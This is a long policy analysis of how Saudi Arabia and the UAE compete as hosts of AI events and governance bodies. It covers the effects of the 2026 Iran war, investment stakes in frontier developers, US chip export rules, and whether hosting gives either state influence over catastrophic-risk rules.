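The two governments want to replace oil income with much the same industries, including AI. Steptoe, an American law firm, describes them as constantly at odds over limited investment money and influence. *From Quiet Competition to Open Rivalry*, an Israeli analysis (Guzansky, 2026), says they also compete for prestige. Saudi Arabia's Regional Headquarters Program, which took effect in 2024, pushes multinationals that do business with Saudi state agencies to base their regional offices in the kingdom instead of Dubai, which had been the usual choice.

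Saudi Arabia and the UAE hold similar events that attract many of the same guests. Riyadh has LEAP, a technology show, and SDAIA's GAIN Summit. Dubai has GITEX, an older technology show, and Dubai AI Week, and Abu Dhabi added AI Everything Abu Dhabi in October 2026. According to TradeArabia's *Ai Everything Abu Dhabi focuses on 'new intelligence order'* (2026), its organisers promised frontier models and business uses of AI from more than 60 countries, as well as "AI-native governance", meaning government built on AI rather than rules for AI.

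Both countries claim first place as hosts. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology calls LEAP "the world's largest tech event" in *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Leads AI Era* (2026), while Rasheed, writing in Gulf News, called the Abu Dhabi event the world's largest "AI-first" summit. The Saudi ministry reported more than 1,000 speakers and 1,800 brands for LEAP but gave no attendance figure. Albarakati's *Dubai crams events delayed by the war into autumn* (2026) reports that GITEX expects 200,000 visitors this December, so the Saudi claim is doubtful if size is measured by visitors. SDAIA has called GAIN the leading platform for the global discussion on AI, and the Dubai Media Office hoped that Dubai AI Week would reinforce the city's place as "a leading platform for shaping the future of AI".

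The UAE has a clear lead in attracting senior politicians. The Dubai Media Office (2026) said more than 60 heads of state and government and their deputies, and over 500 ministers, would attend the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2026. These are the organisers' own figures from the day before the opening, and the summit covers government in general, not just AI. Still, the press account of the opening of Riyadh's GAIN summit in 2024 listed no foreign head of government.

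It is harder to find a role in AI governance that both countries have sought. The best example of such a contest is in finance. In 2009 the Gulf states chose Riyadh over Abu Dhabi as the seat of a monetary council for their planned single currency, and the UAE left the project within weeks, according to *Saudi Arabia and the UAE Publicly Reconcile* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. There is no comparable record for AI. No Saudi bid for the 2028 AI summit has come to light. The UAE says it won the right to host the 2029 meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund with the most votes, but the Dubai Media Office's *UAE to host Annual Meetings of World Bank Group and IMF 2029* does not name the other candidates.

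The political break between the two countries has damaged at least one event. It came into the open in December 2025, when a Saudi-led coalition bombed a UAE-linked weapons shipment in Yemen. About 30 Emirati companies were listed for the World Defense Show in Riyadh the following February, but none appeared, and the organisers turned the space meant for EDGE, an Abu Dhabi arms maker, into a coffee shop, according to Semafor's *UAE edged out of Riyadh defense fair* (2026). Some companies based in the UAE also had trouble getting Saudi visas, which would hinder attendance at any conference. The effect on AI events is unclear because the war pushed the main spring ones into the autumn, and the two governments publicly reconciled on 21 July, before they could take place. Steptoe doubts that the reconciliation is deep and considers more open competition possible if relations with Iran become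 more stable, so Emirati companies could again be absent from events in Riyadh.

### Different specialities

Saudi Arabia has concentrated on organisations with a broad membership but few frontier developers. Its ethics centre is under UNESCO's auspices, it has a charter for the Islamic world with ICESCO, and it hosts the Digital Cooperation Organization, most of whose members are developing countries. The UAE is stronger when the subject is the most capable models. It will host the 2028 summit, two Emirati organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a researcher in Abu Dhabi sits on the UN Scientific Panel. It also hosts data centres for American developers.

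The two countries' roles overlap. Both had a member on the UN's earlier advisory body, and both have a nominee advising the International AI Safety Report. Both also court developing countries, Saudi Arabia through its standing organisations and the UAE through its $1 billion export-finance programme for Africa. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN wants the same chips and tenants as the UAE's G42. The two countries are therefore most likely to compete for companies and over who speaks for states without advanced AI, and less likely to compete for UNESCO's attention.

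Saudi Arabia and the UAE have sometimes backed each other's positions. In June 2026 the UAE aligned itself with the Arab Group's statement on AI, which the Saudi ambassador delivered. The UAE is also a member of ICESCO, so it approved the Riyadh Charter if the publishers are right that all 53 members did. But such support takes little commitment, since a government rarely breaks with its bloc over a general text. When Saudi Arabia proposed its ethics centre to UNESCO, the press named only Kuwait and Oman as supporters.

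Attendance at each other's summits would be better evidence. The next chances to observe it are the GAIN Summit in September 2027, to which SDAIA could invite Omar Al Olama to discuss plans for 2028, and the 2028 summit in the UAE. If the Saudi government sent only a junior official to the 2028 summit, or announced a rival event for the same month, that would indicate a real contest over AI governance.

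### The Digital Cooperation Organization

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is the one permanent intergovernmental body in this field with its seat in Riyadh. Five countries launched it in 2020 to develop their digital economies, and by 2025 it had 16 members. A declaration by the Digital Cooperation Organization (2025) lists them:

- Gulf states: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia
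- Other Arab states: Djibouti, Jordan and Morocco
- Africa south of the Sahara: The Gambia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda
- South Asia: Bangladesh and Pakistan
- Europe: Cyprus and Greece

The UAE is the only member of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), the six-state regional bloc, that does not belong to the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO). It is also not among the eight candidates whose applications the DCO's council approved in August 2026. Alriyadh Daily's *Digital Cooperation Organization Confirms Eight Candidate Countries in Historic Membership Expansion* lists these as Albania, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Lebanon, Palestine, Syria and Zambia.

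Neither government seems to have explained the Emirati absence. The dispute over the monetary council suggests that Abu Dhabi dislikes joining bodies that Riyadh leads, but the UAE has stayed in the GCC, which also has its headquarters in Riyadh. Bad relations do not keep a neighbour out for good either, since Qatar joined after Saudi Arabia and the UAE had blockaded it from 2017 to 2021. The UAE may see little to gain, because its digital economy is already more developed than those of most members.

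Saudi Arabia has a strong position inside the DCO. It chaired the first executive committee, whose members included Bahrain and Jordan, according to a communiqué that the Oman Observer printed with two other names left blank. But Jordan presided over the general assembly of February 2025. Nvidia, TikTok and Deloitte have joined as observers, according to Arab News' *DCO member states adopt statement on radical digital progress*. Observers cannot vote but can contribute to the organisation's projects.

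The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) has done little on AI so far. Its main AI text is still the very general Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration of 2022. The DCO's guide for observers lists "Ethical AI" as one of the initiatives in its 2025–2028 agenda, alongside electronic waste and foreign investment. Two of its members, Cyprus and Greece, are already bound by the EU's AI Act, which is far stricter than the 2022 declaration.

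Unlike the AI summit series, though, the DCO has a permanent staff, bylaws and members who meet repeatedly. If its members wanted a common position on reporting serious AI incidents, the staff could start drafting one next month and check on it three years later. The UAE has no equivalent for after 2028. But none of the DCO's members or candidates has a frontier developer, and it would need Nvidia or another observer to bring in outside expertise.

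### A calendar of events, 2024 to 2028

The calendar below includes the main technology shows, because both governments use them to announce AI projects.

| Date | Event | Place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 September 2024 | GAIN Summit, third edition | Riyadh | Held |
| December 2024 | UN Internet Governance Forum | Riyadh | Held |
| April 2025 | Dubai AI Week | Dubai | Held |
| February 2026 | World Governments Summit | Dubai | Held before the war |
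| 31 August–3 September 2026 | LEAP and DeepFest | Riyadh | Held after a move from April |
| 14–17 September 2026 | UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI | Riyadh | Held |
| October 2026 | AI Everything Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi | Held |
| 26–27 October 2026 | Dubai AI Festival | Dubai | Held after a move from 7–8 April |
| November 2026 | Dubai Future Week | Dubai | Held |
| 7–11 December 2026 | GITEX Global | Dubai | Due |
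| 7–9 September 2027 | GAIN Summit, fourth edition | Riyadh | Moved from September 2026 |
| 2027, no date yet | UN World Data Forum | Riyadh | Moved from November 2026 |
| 2028, no date yet | AI summit series | UAE | Planned |

Both of the UN-linked meetings on this list that were held by the end of 2026 took place in Riyadh. The Emirati events are mostly trade shows or the government's own conferences. In AI governance, the UAE's reputation as the more international host therefore depends largely on a summit that has not happened yet.

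Few of the event dates clash. Before the war, LEAP and Dubai AI Week were both scheduled for April 2026, but an executive could have attended both on one trip. Riyadh hosts GAIN in September 2027, and that year's main international AI summit is in Geneva in June.

### What the war did to Emirati events

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated against American allies in the region, hitting the airports of Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Doha. On 2 March the State Department urged Americans to leave more than a dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. This account comes from Northstar Meetings Group's *Iran War Forces Events in Middle East to Cancel, Postpone*.

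The UAE suffered most in the first months. By 7 April organisers there had cancelled 17 events and postponed 50, according to figures from Northbourne Advisory, a communications firm in Qatar, reported in Skift's *Gulf Events Market Splits. Regional Attendees Push On, Western Delegates Pull Back* (2026). Skift adds that 269 events across the Gulf had been rescheduled. This is probably a mistake, because Northbourne's chief executive later said his firm was tracking 285 events in four countries, of which organisers had postponed 97 and cancelled 50 (Kerr-Stevens, in *Beyond the Cancellation Count*).

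Events met different fates:

- Cancelled: the UITP public transport summit in Dubai and a JPMorgan investment conference. A ceasefire collapsed in July, and in August organisers cancelled concerts in Abu Dhabi.
- Moved to 2027: the M&I Expo in Abu Dhabi, and Token2049, a cryptocurrency conference in Dubai that drew about 15,000 people in 2025.
- Moved to later in 2026: Middle East Energy and the AIM Congress, an investment conference, both from April to September. The Arabian Travel Market opened in September after two changes of date.

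The Dubai AI Festival was rescheduled for October. It is unclear whether the rest of Dubai AI Week was also rescheduled, including the AI Retreat and the Dubai Assembly for AI, where more of the policy discussion was likely to happen. Dubai had more than 100 shows planned for the last four months of the year, so organisers were competing for the same halls and sponsors.

### What the war did to Saudi events

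Saudi Arabia had less disruption in the spring, though it lost its Formula 1 race, and an American football tournament moved from Riyadh to Los Angeles. By September its position as a host looked better than the UAE's. LEAP had gone ahead, and UNESCO's forum was about to bring officials from dozens of countries to Riyadh.

Then the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls much of Yemen, escalated their attacks. They struck the headquarters of the oil company Aramco and Riyadh's international airport, where at least 18 people died, as reported by Azhari, Maccioni and colleagues (2026), in *Saudi Arabia postpones its 'Davos in the Desert' conference after attacks*. Three large meetings fell within nine days:

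- On 15 October the European Union postponed its summit with the Gulf states, due in Saudi Arabia on 24 October. It gave no reason (Al-Monitor's *EU and Gulf states postpone summit due in Saudi Arabia* (2026)).
- On 19 October the organisers of the Future Investment Initiative (FII), the kingdom's main investment conference, put it off. It will now run from 25 to 28 October 2027.
- By 23 October the statistics authority had moved the UN World Data Forum from November to 2027, without setting a new date.

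The official explanations do not mention the attacks. The FII's organisers said they wanted an anniversary edition of the right scale and quality, and the statistics authority cited participants' experience and wide international participation, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia postpones UN World Data Forum and Saudi Statistics Forum* (2026). These reasons are partly true, since few foreigners will travel through an airport that has just been bombed. SDAIA gave a similar-sounding reason for postponing GAIN, but it did so in August, before this series of attacks.

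The Dubai AI Festival opened on 26 October, the day the FII was due to open in Riyadh. The two countries had swapped places in about six months, and very little of that was due to their own plans.

None of the organisers mentioned here moved an event across the Saudi-Emirati border, as some would have if Riyadh and the Emirati cities were close substitutes. They cancelled, postponed or, in the case of the football tournament, moved to another continent. This is only weak evidence against direct competition, because both countries were under threat and nervous guests may not have distinguished between them. It does suggest that an attack on one country hurts the other's business as a host.

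### Insurance, flights and guests' confidence

An event can fail without damage to its venue. Standard cancellation policies exclude war and terrorism, so organisers buy that cover separately. Kerr-Stevens explains that the London market that prices it also prices cover for ships and aircraft. When insurers raised their estimate of the risk for the whole Gulf, even organisers in quiet cities paid more or lost their cover. Exhibits got stuck in ports, and foreign airlines were slower than Gulf carriers to resume flights.

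Northbourne found that events with mostly foreign guests were among the first to cancel, while those with regional audiences held up better, as micebook (2026) reported. About 40,000 people attended a religious tourism conference in Madinah in the spring. Kerr-Stevens blames the conflict less than contradictory information about which events were still on. However, he sells communications advice, so he has an interest in that conclusion, and clearer information would not have reopened the airspace. The finding about foreign guests is more convincing because it fits what happened to Token2049 and the FII, which had expected the heads of Goldman Sachs and Citi.

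This affects the two countries' AI ambitions differently. Many guests at Riyadh's forums come from the region or from governments that value the invitation, and UNESCO's forum went ahead during a month of Houthi attacks. The World Data Forum shows the limits of that advantage. A summit on frontier AI depends on a few dozen people from American and Chinese companies and governments, whose security staff and insurers can keep them at home. If the State Department again told Americans to leave the UAE a month before the 2028 summit, most ministers might still come, but the summit would lack the people with authority over the most capable models.

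The UAE can reduce that risk only in part. From July to December 2026, Etihad and Abu Dhabi's culture and tourism department gave foreign visitors automatic medical cover. This was sensible for tourists, but it does not help a company whose chief executive cannot fly home. Small negotiations can move elsewhere or online. Some participants joined President Macron's November meeting on AI safety by video, and the FII held a conference in Miami during the spring fighting, with President Trump as its main speaker. Emirati officials could settle most of the 2028 declaration in such meetings beforehand, which would protect the text if the summit had to shrink. Moving the whole summit abroad would be harder, because the series has no charter and so no procedure for replacing a host, and the UAE would lose much of the prestige it wants from hosting.

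## Does hosting give either state influence over catastrophic-risk rules?

Hosting has not yet given Saudi Arabia or the UAE any visible influence over rules on catastrophic risk. Neither government is known to have strengthened a text on the subject or brokered an agreement on it between rival powers, though quiet diplomacy often leaves no public record. The UAE has more bargaining power as an investor and data-centre site than as a host. It has used that power to obtain advanced chips, with no sign that it has also sought safety rules.

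### Hosting as a way to raise a country's standing

The simplest explanation for Gulf hosting is that it brings prestige. *Status Seekers* (2010), Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko's study of China and Russia, describes three ways for a state to improve its standing: imitate the leading powers, compete with them directly, or excel at something they do not dominate, which it calls social creativity. Hosting fits the third, because a state that is unlikely to have the best AI model can still host the largest gathering of ministers. The UAE is in that position. According to i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026), it does not aim to rival American models or chips and wants to build the infrastructure they need.

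Much of the benefit of hosting also comes whether or not the summit agrees on anything demanding. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were left out of the official outcome. A host that can get investment and good publicity with a mild declaration has little reason to risk pushing for a stronger one.

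Some critics of AI ethics go further and argue that such talk does harm. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, argued in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019) that industry keeps ethical debates going to buy time, distract the public and delay regulation. The equivalent charge against Riyadh would be that its charters and forums take the place of law.

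That criticism seems only partly fair. Showing that ethics texts displaced stricter rules would require evidence that stricter rules were coming, and neither Gulf government seems to have been preparing any for frontier models. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti also warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) against dismissing moral argument altogether because companies have misused it. Agreed Arabic terms for AI or a course for regulators can be useful even if the sponsor mainly wants prestige.

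Status can lead to influence, since a government that others respect as a host may find it easier to get its proposals heard. But this helps only if the government makes proposals, and neither state has made a detailed one on catastrophic risk.

### The 2024 Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh

The UN's Internet Governance Forum, held in Riyadh from 15 to 19 December 2024, is a good test of whether hosting brings influence, because critics of Saudi Arabia took part and left their own record of the event. The UN secretary-general convenes the forum every year for governments, companies, engineers and activists. It covers the internet in general, with AI as one of several subjects, and makes no binding decisions.

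The objections began more than a year before the forum opened. On 12 October 2023, more than 70 digital and human rights organisations asked António Guterres to reverse the choice of Riyadh, according to *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024) by ALQST, a Saudi human rights group based in London. In September 2024, more than 40 groups asked the kingdom to free everyone it had imprisoned for online speech. It had not done so three days before the forum, according to a joint statement published that day by Human Rights Watch (2024).

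The groups made several distinct arguments:

- The choice of host contradicted the forum's own values. Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia must free detainees jailed for their online expression* (2024) pointed out that human rights were one of that year's themes.
- The forum would make the UN look complicit. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement* (2024) warned of an impression that UN bodies and participants were "turning a blind eye" to abuses. This was notable because the initiative includes technology companies as well as rights groups.
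- Activists might not be safe. Access Now's *Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2024* (2024) described a country with no civic space.

Guterres did not move the forum. In his opening message, he called for collective efforts to build an open, free and safe internet, according to the United Nations. The Saudi hosts opened by proposing a global agreement to make AI accountable, transparent and fair, along with a global digital identity system, Computer Weekly reported. Campaigners called the proposals hypocrisy. Abdullah Alswaha, the communications minister, described the kingdom's approach to AI as proactive and for the good of humanity, in a Saudi press release carried by The Manila Times (2024).

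On 18 December, Human Rights Watch and ALQST held a workshop on the UN's new cybercrime treaty. The video and transcript disappeared from the internet hours after they were uploaded, according to Middle East Eye's *Why did online footage of a 'historic' UN panel in Riyadh disappear?*. ALQST says that hackers attacked two sessions on human rights, that the sessions' content briefly vanished from the forum's website, and that someone took human rights material from an exhibition stand. It blamed "apparent interference" by the Saudi authorities. The groups asked the UN to investigate, but the outcome is unclear.

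The Internet Governance Forum reported 307 sessions and more than 10,000 participants from 144 countries at its Riyadh meeting. The official outcome was a set of "messages" for decision-makers. The forum's staff drafted them from main points supplied by session organisers, according to the forum's *Riyadh IGF Messages*. The messages called for responsible, fair and accountable AI development. IISD lists other requests, such as turning the Global Digital Compact into a practical framework. Digital Watch's *Closing Ceremony* (2024) reports that Vint Cerf, a designer of the early internet who chaired the forum's leadership panel, said at the end that the forum needed more concrete outputs to earn a permanent place in the UN.

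Saudi Arabia therefore hosted a well-attended meeting but did not control its main text. By Tallberg's test, the messages on AI would probably have been much the same if the meeting had been held in Norway, which hosted the next forum in June 2025. Saudi Arabia also published its own Riyadh Declaration on AI alongside the UN outcome, and a casual reader could easily confuse the two.

The forum is weaker evidence than one might expect that Saudi Arabia hosts such events to improve its reputation. Hosting gave critics a reason to write about Saudi prisoners for more than a year, and companies and journalists who seldom follow the subject heard about the prisoners. If Saudi Arabia hoped to improve its image among Western activists, it failed. UN bodies were less deterred, since UNESCO held its AI ethics forum in Riyadh less than two years later. Hosting may improve the country's image only among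 other governments.

The episode also matters for catastrophic risk because a serious meeting on frontier AI needs whistleblowers and independent testers who can criticise governments and companies in public. Some of them may stay away if they fear for their safety or expect their words to be removed from the record. The same concern will arise in Abu Dhabi in 2028, because the UAE also imprisons people for what they say online.

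### Could a Gulf state broker between the powers?

The opposite view is that a third country on good terms with both the United States and China could be useful to them, because they distrust each other. Each has built its own AI grouping, and neither wants to join the other's. Both Gulf states have acted as intermediaries on other subjects. The UAE has mediated prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, and Saudi Arabia hosted talks between American and Russian officials in Riyadh in February 2025.

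There is demand for a broker on AI. At a private dialogue in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, officials and experts doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters. Their example was responding to an incident involving an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. This issue is narrow enough for a host to take on. Neither government would have to accept a limit on its own developers, and both would want warning of such an incident.

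Writers who credit the UAE with influence mostly mean its role in the AI business. Soliman (2026), in *Emirates of AI*, a report published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calls the country "an emerging architect" of the AI ecosystem because of how fast it has built up its capabilities. Al Shamsi and Al Hammadi (2026), in *The UAE-US partnership and the rise of ‘algo-diplomacy’*, see a new form of cooperation in the ties between Abu Dhabi and Silicon Valley. Both claims may be right, but neither is about safety rules.

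SDAIA probably changed the Riyadh Charter, and an Emirati official co-wrote the summary of a 2025 ITU dialogue. These are the closest things to a documented success, but neither involved a compromise between rivals on AI risk.

Other countries with less money have done at least as much. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026 with the ITU's secretary-general and the head of the software company Salesforce. Tanner and colleagues describe a body of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives such as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. They name members from eight governments, including Estonia, Singapore and Togo, but none from Saudi Arabia or the UAE. The commission's priority is to reach the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it too is mainly about access.

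Britain offers the best precedent for lasting influence. As a host in 2023, it commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Participants in the July dialogue said that the report's main risk categories, such as misuse and malfunction, now appear in Chinese AI law. They also thought that international forums were converging on a common list of risks, partly because of that report and the one by the UN's scientists. Their remarks are anonymous, and Chinese lawyers could have reached similar categories on their own. If the participants are right, though, Britain influenced how a rival power thinks about AI risks without needing it to sign a strict declaration.

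This supports the idea that hosting can matter for catastrophic risk, but neither Gulf state has commissioned anything comparable, so it isn't evidence that their hosting has mattered so far. The Indian summit shows the risk of relying on the venue alone. Nolan found that people who hoped it would produce a real coalition of middle powers enjoyed the conversations but left unimpressed.

### Shares in frontier developers

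An investor may be able to ask AI companies for things that a summit host cannot. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which G42 and the sovereign investor Mubadala launched in 2024, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. Semafor considers the UAE the Gulf state most exposed to privately held AI companies. Saudi money has gone into xAI through Kingdom Holding, an investment company in which the Saudi sovereign fund owns about 17%.

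MGX took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 and said it was pleased to support the company's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (The National, 2026). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. The statement required nothing of MGX. In return for its money, MGX could reasonably have asked Anthropic to report regularly on the results of dangerous-capability tests and to promise to let outside evaluators see models before release.

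Investors' limited rights make such requests hard to enforce. In a staff memo leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Gulf investment should be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" so that investors would gain no leverage, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. The investment site InterCapital explains that a five-member trust also holds a special class of Anthropic shares that lets it eventually appoint a majority of the board. An ordinary shareholder therefore can't take control of the board, even with a very large stake.

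Amodei conceded that the arrangement was not foolproof, because the implicit promise of money in future rounds can still give an investor some influence. An investor has that influence mainly before a deal. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and can now raise money by selling shares to the public, so it depends less on any single fund. Gulf funds have a better chance of influencing OpenAI, with which they were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion in November (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A fund that wanted a commitment on outside testing could ask for it before signing.

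Safety advocates probably should not want this to work. Amodei restricted Gulf investors because he feared that authoritarian governments would gain power over advanced AI. A fund with the right to delay a dangerous model could also use it to demand early access or to oppose a safeguard that its government disliked. Barriers to such influence block useful demands as well as harmful ones. Asking for test results to be published is safer than holding a veto because everyone benefits from the information, including people who distrust Abu Dhabi.

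### Chips, data centres and government contracts

Land, energy and fast construction give the Gulf states a different kind of leverage. The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is due to become one of the largest AI infrastructure projects outside the United States. But its computing power relies on American chips, so the UAE's freedom to act depends on US export terms.

US terms for exporting advanced chips to the two states were strict until July 2026. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell processors to G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and HUMAIN had spoken of 600,000 over three years.

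The new rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July and treats three groups of buyers differently:

- Emirati government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence. This does not extend to state-owned companies.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can also do so, but their approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. They are meant to have become American companies by then.
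- Eight American companies can bring in chips for their own use: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list.

Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or a place on the approved list, and a decision on an application is due within 30 days.

The rule does not appear to prevent G42 from putting safety terms in a lease, including inspections of how a tenant protects its models. But it weakens G42's bargaining position with tenants, because OpenAI or Microsoft can now import chips without going through G42. They still need Emirati land, electricity and permits, so the government has more leverage than its company. If G42 becomes American, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised, Washington will gain oversight of it and Abu Dhabi will probably lose some say over its contracts.

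Washington's earlier conditions were meant to prevent theft and diversion, mainly to China. They did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, but they were still relevant to catastrophic risk because a thief who stole a model's weights would gain all its abilities without its developer's safeguards. According to Just Security, the new rule removes limits on remote Chinese access to computing power in the UAE, because those limits were part of export licences that no longer apply. Model weights may also become harder to protect, as American officials have less visibility and legal authority there.

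The easing of US export controls for the UAE is the clearest known example of Emirati influence on AI policy. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American aims, including the war against Iran, as the reasons, and does not mention hosting. According to Just Security, business ties between the Trump family and Sheikh Tahnoon may have helped the deal, and the UAE seems to have made no new security commitments in return.

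The UAE could replace the lost conditions with its own. It could set a minimum standard of physical and digital security for any site that holds a frontier model, open those sites to American inspectors and publish what the inspectors find. Developers would not have to agree to limits on their models. The UAE could build on the assurance framework that G42 announced in February 2026 for the American-led Pax Silica group (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026).

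Saudi Arabia remains subject to licensing, so American officials can still attach security conditions to chips for HUMAIN. This gives Riyadh less freedom than Abu Dhabi but may make its data centres easier to trust.

War has weakened both states' position. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers there went offline in early March and were still down when Just Security published its analysis in July. Before the war, the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the two years it takes in the United States. Just Security estimates that a six-month delay, somewhat higher construction costs and war insurance would together make an Emirati site less profitable than an American one. A country competing to host data centres in that market can't impose many conditions that its rivals don't.

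Government contracts are a more promising route in the near term. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under one of them, OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decision and can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it. Another is a five-year agreement to bring the models to Emirati businesses, schools and government.

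A government that buys on this scale could add contract terms asking for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, notice of serious incidents anywhere in the world, and a tested way to switch the system off. Neither investors' rights nor American export rules would prevent this. OpenAI might refuse, but it has worked hard to win this customer. Other governments could copy the terms.

### Who decides about frontier models in late 2026

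Developers still make most of the important decisions, including what to train, which tests to run and when to release a model, subject to California's law and the EU's rules. Participants in the July dialogue complained that outsiders see little of how companies reduce risk internally beyond what the companies publish. One cited a recent breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The breach of data and credentials occurred while OpenAI researchers were testing unreleased models, and no summit host could have prevented it.

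The US government has taken a larger role this year. Under an executive order of 2 June, officials designate "covered frontier models" in a classified process, and developers can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and Tanner and colleagues note that it does not explain what officials should look for beyond whether a model is covered. A separate government centre has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

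The word "voluntary" is somewhat misleading. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October analysis of the episode, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. No AI summit has had that kind of power over conduct. Many governments in Pax Silica now want assurances that they will keep access to American models.

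China sets the rules for its own AI developers, so a Gulf state that wanted to influence those rules would have to reach Chinese policymakers. Neither Saudi Arabia's nor the UAE's conferences are known for attracting them. Experts at the July dialogue disagreed about whether these policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of AGI, or whether recent American actions and new models had already begun to change their minds.

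### Ties to Washington and Beijing

The American government dislikes global rules for AI and has said so at the summits as well as at the UN. In New Delhi, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight and advised countries to build their "sovereign" AI on American technology because, he said, complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic. In Geneva, a lower-ranking American official spoke about adoption and economic growth.

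The UAE has joined most of the initiatives Washington offers in place of global rules. It entered Pax Silica in January 2026. In June it signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as did Bahrain and Qatar. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the number of signatories at 35 economies. The joint statement, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, promises a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and joint exports of AI technology but contains nothing on catastrophic risk.

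Reports of a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, emerged on 16 November. It is meant to strengthen efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The declaration is closer to frontier safety than the June statement because it could cover the theft of a model.

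Saudi Arabia is less closely tied to these groups. It was not a member of Pax Silica in January, when Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said talks about Saudi membership were in their "early stages", The National (2026) reported. He also noted that Saudi Arabia already had a large bilateral AI deal with the United States, according to Gulf News' *Major move*. Saudi Arabia is not listed among the Gulf signatories of the June statement or the San Francisco Declaration.

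Neither state seems to have joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, although the available lists are incomplete. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia and others. Seven more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). Participants in the July dialogue thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments, so the Gulf states have probably lost little by staying out.

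Both governments need American chips and security, and both do business with China, though Saudi Arabia looks like the more neutral broker on paper because it belongs to fewer American groups. Just Security found no visible Emirati concession on relations with Beijing in return for the new export status. The UAE may therefore still be able to talk to both sides, though Chinese officials have reason to wonder how independent it is.

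American pressure will matter particularly for the UAE's 2028 summit. G42's approval for chips lapses eleven weeks before the June 2027 Geneva summit, so Emirati officials will likely be working on its renewal or replacement while they prepare for 2028. President Trump will still be in office that year. An Emirati draft with binding limits on frontier developers would put the UAE at odds with the government that controls its supply of chips. The UAE could much more easily propose protecting model weights, because Washington already wants this and the UAE has just signed a declaration on a closely related subject.
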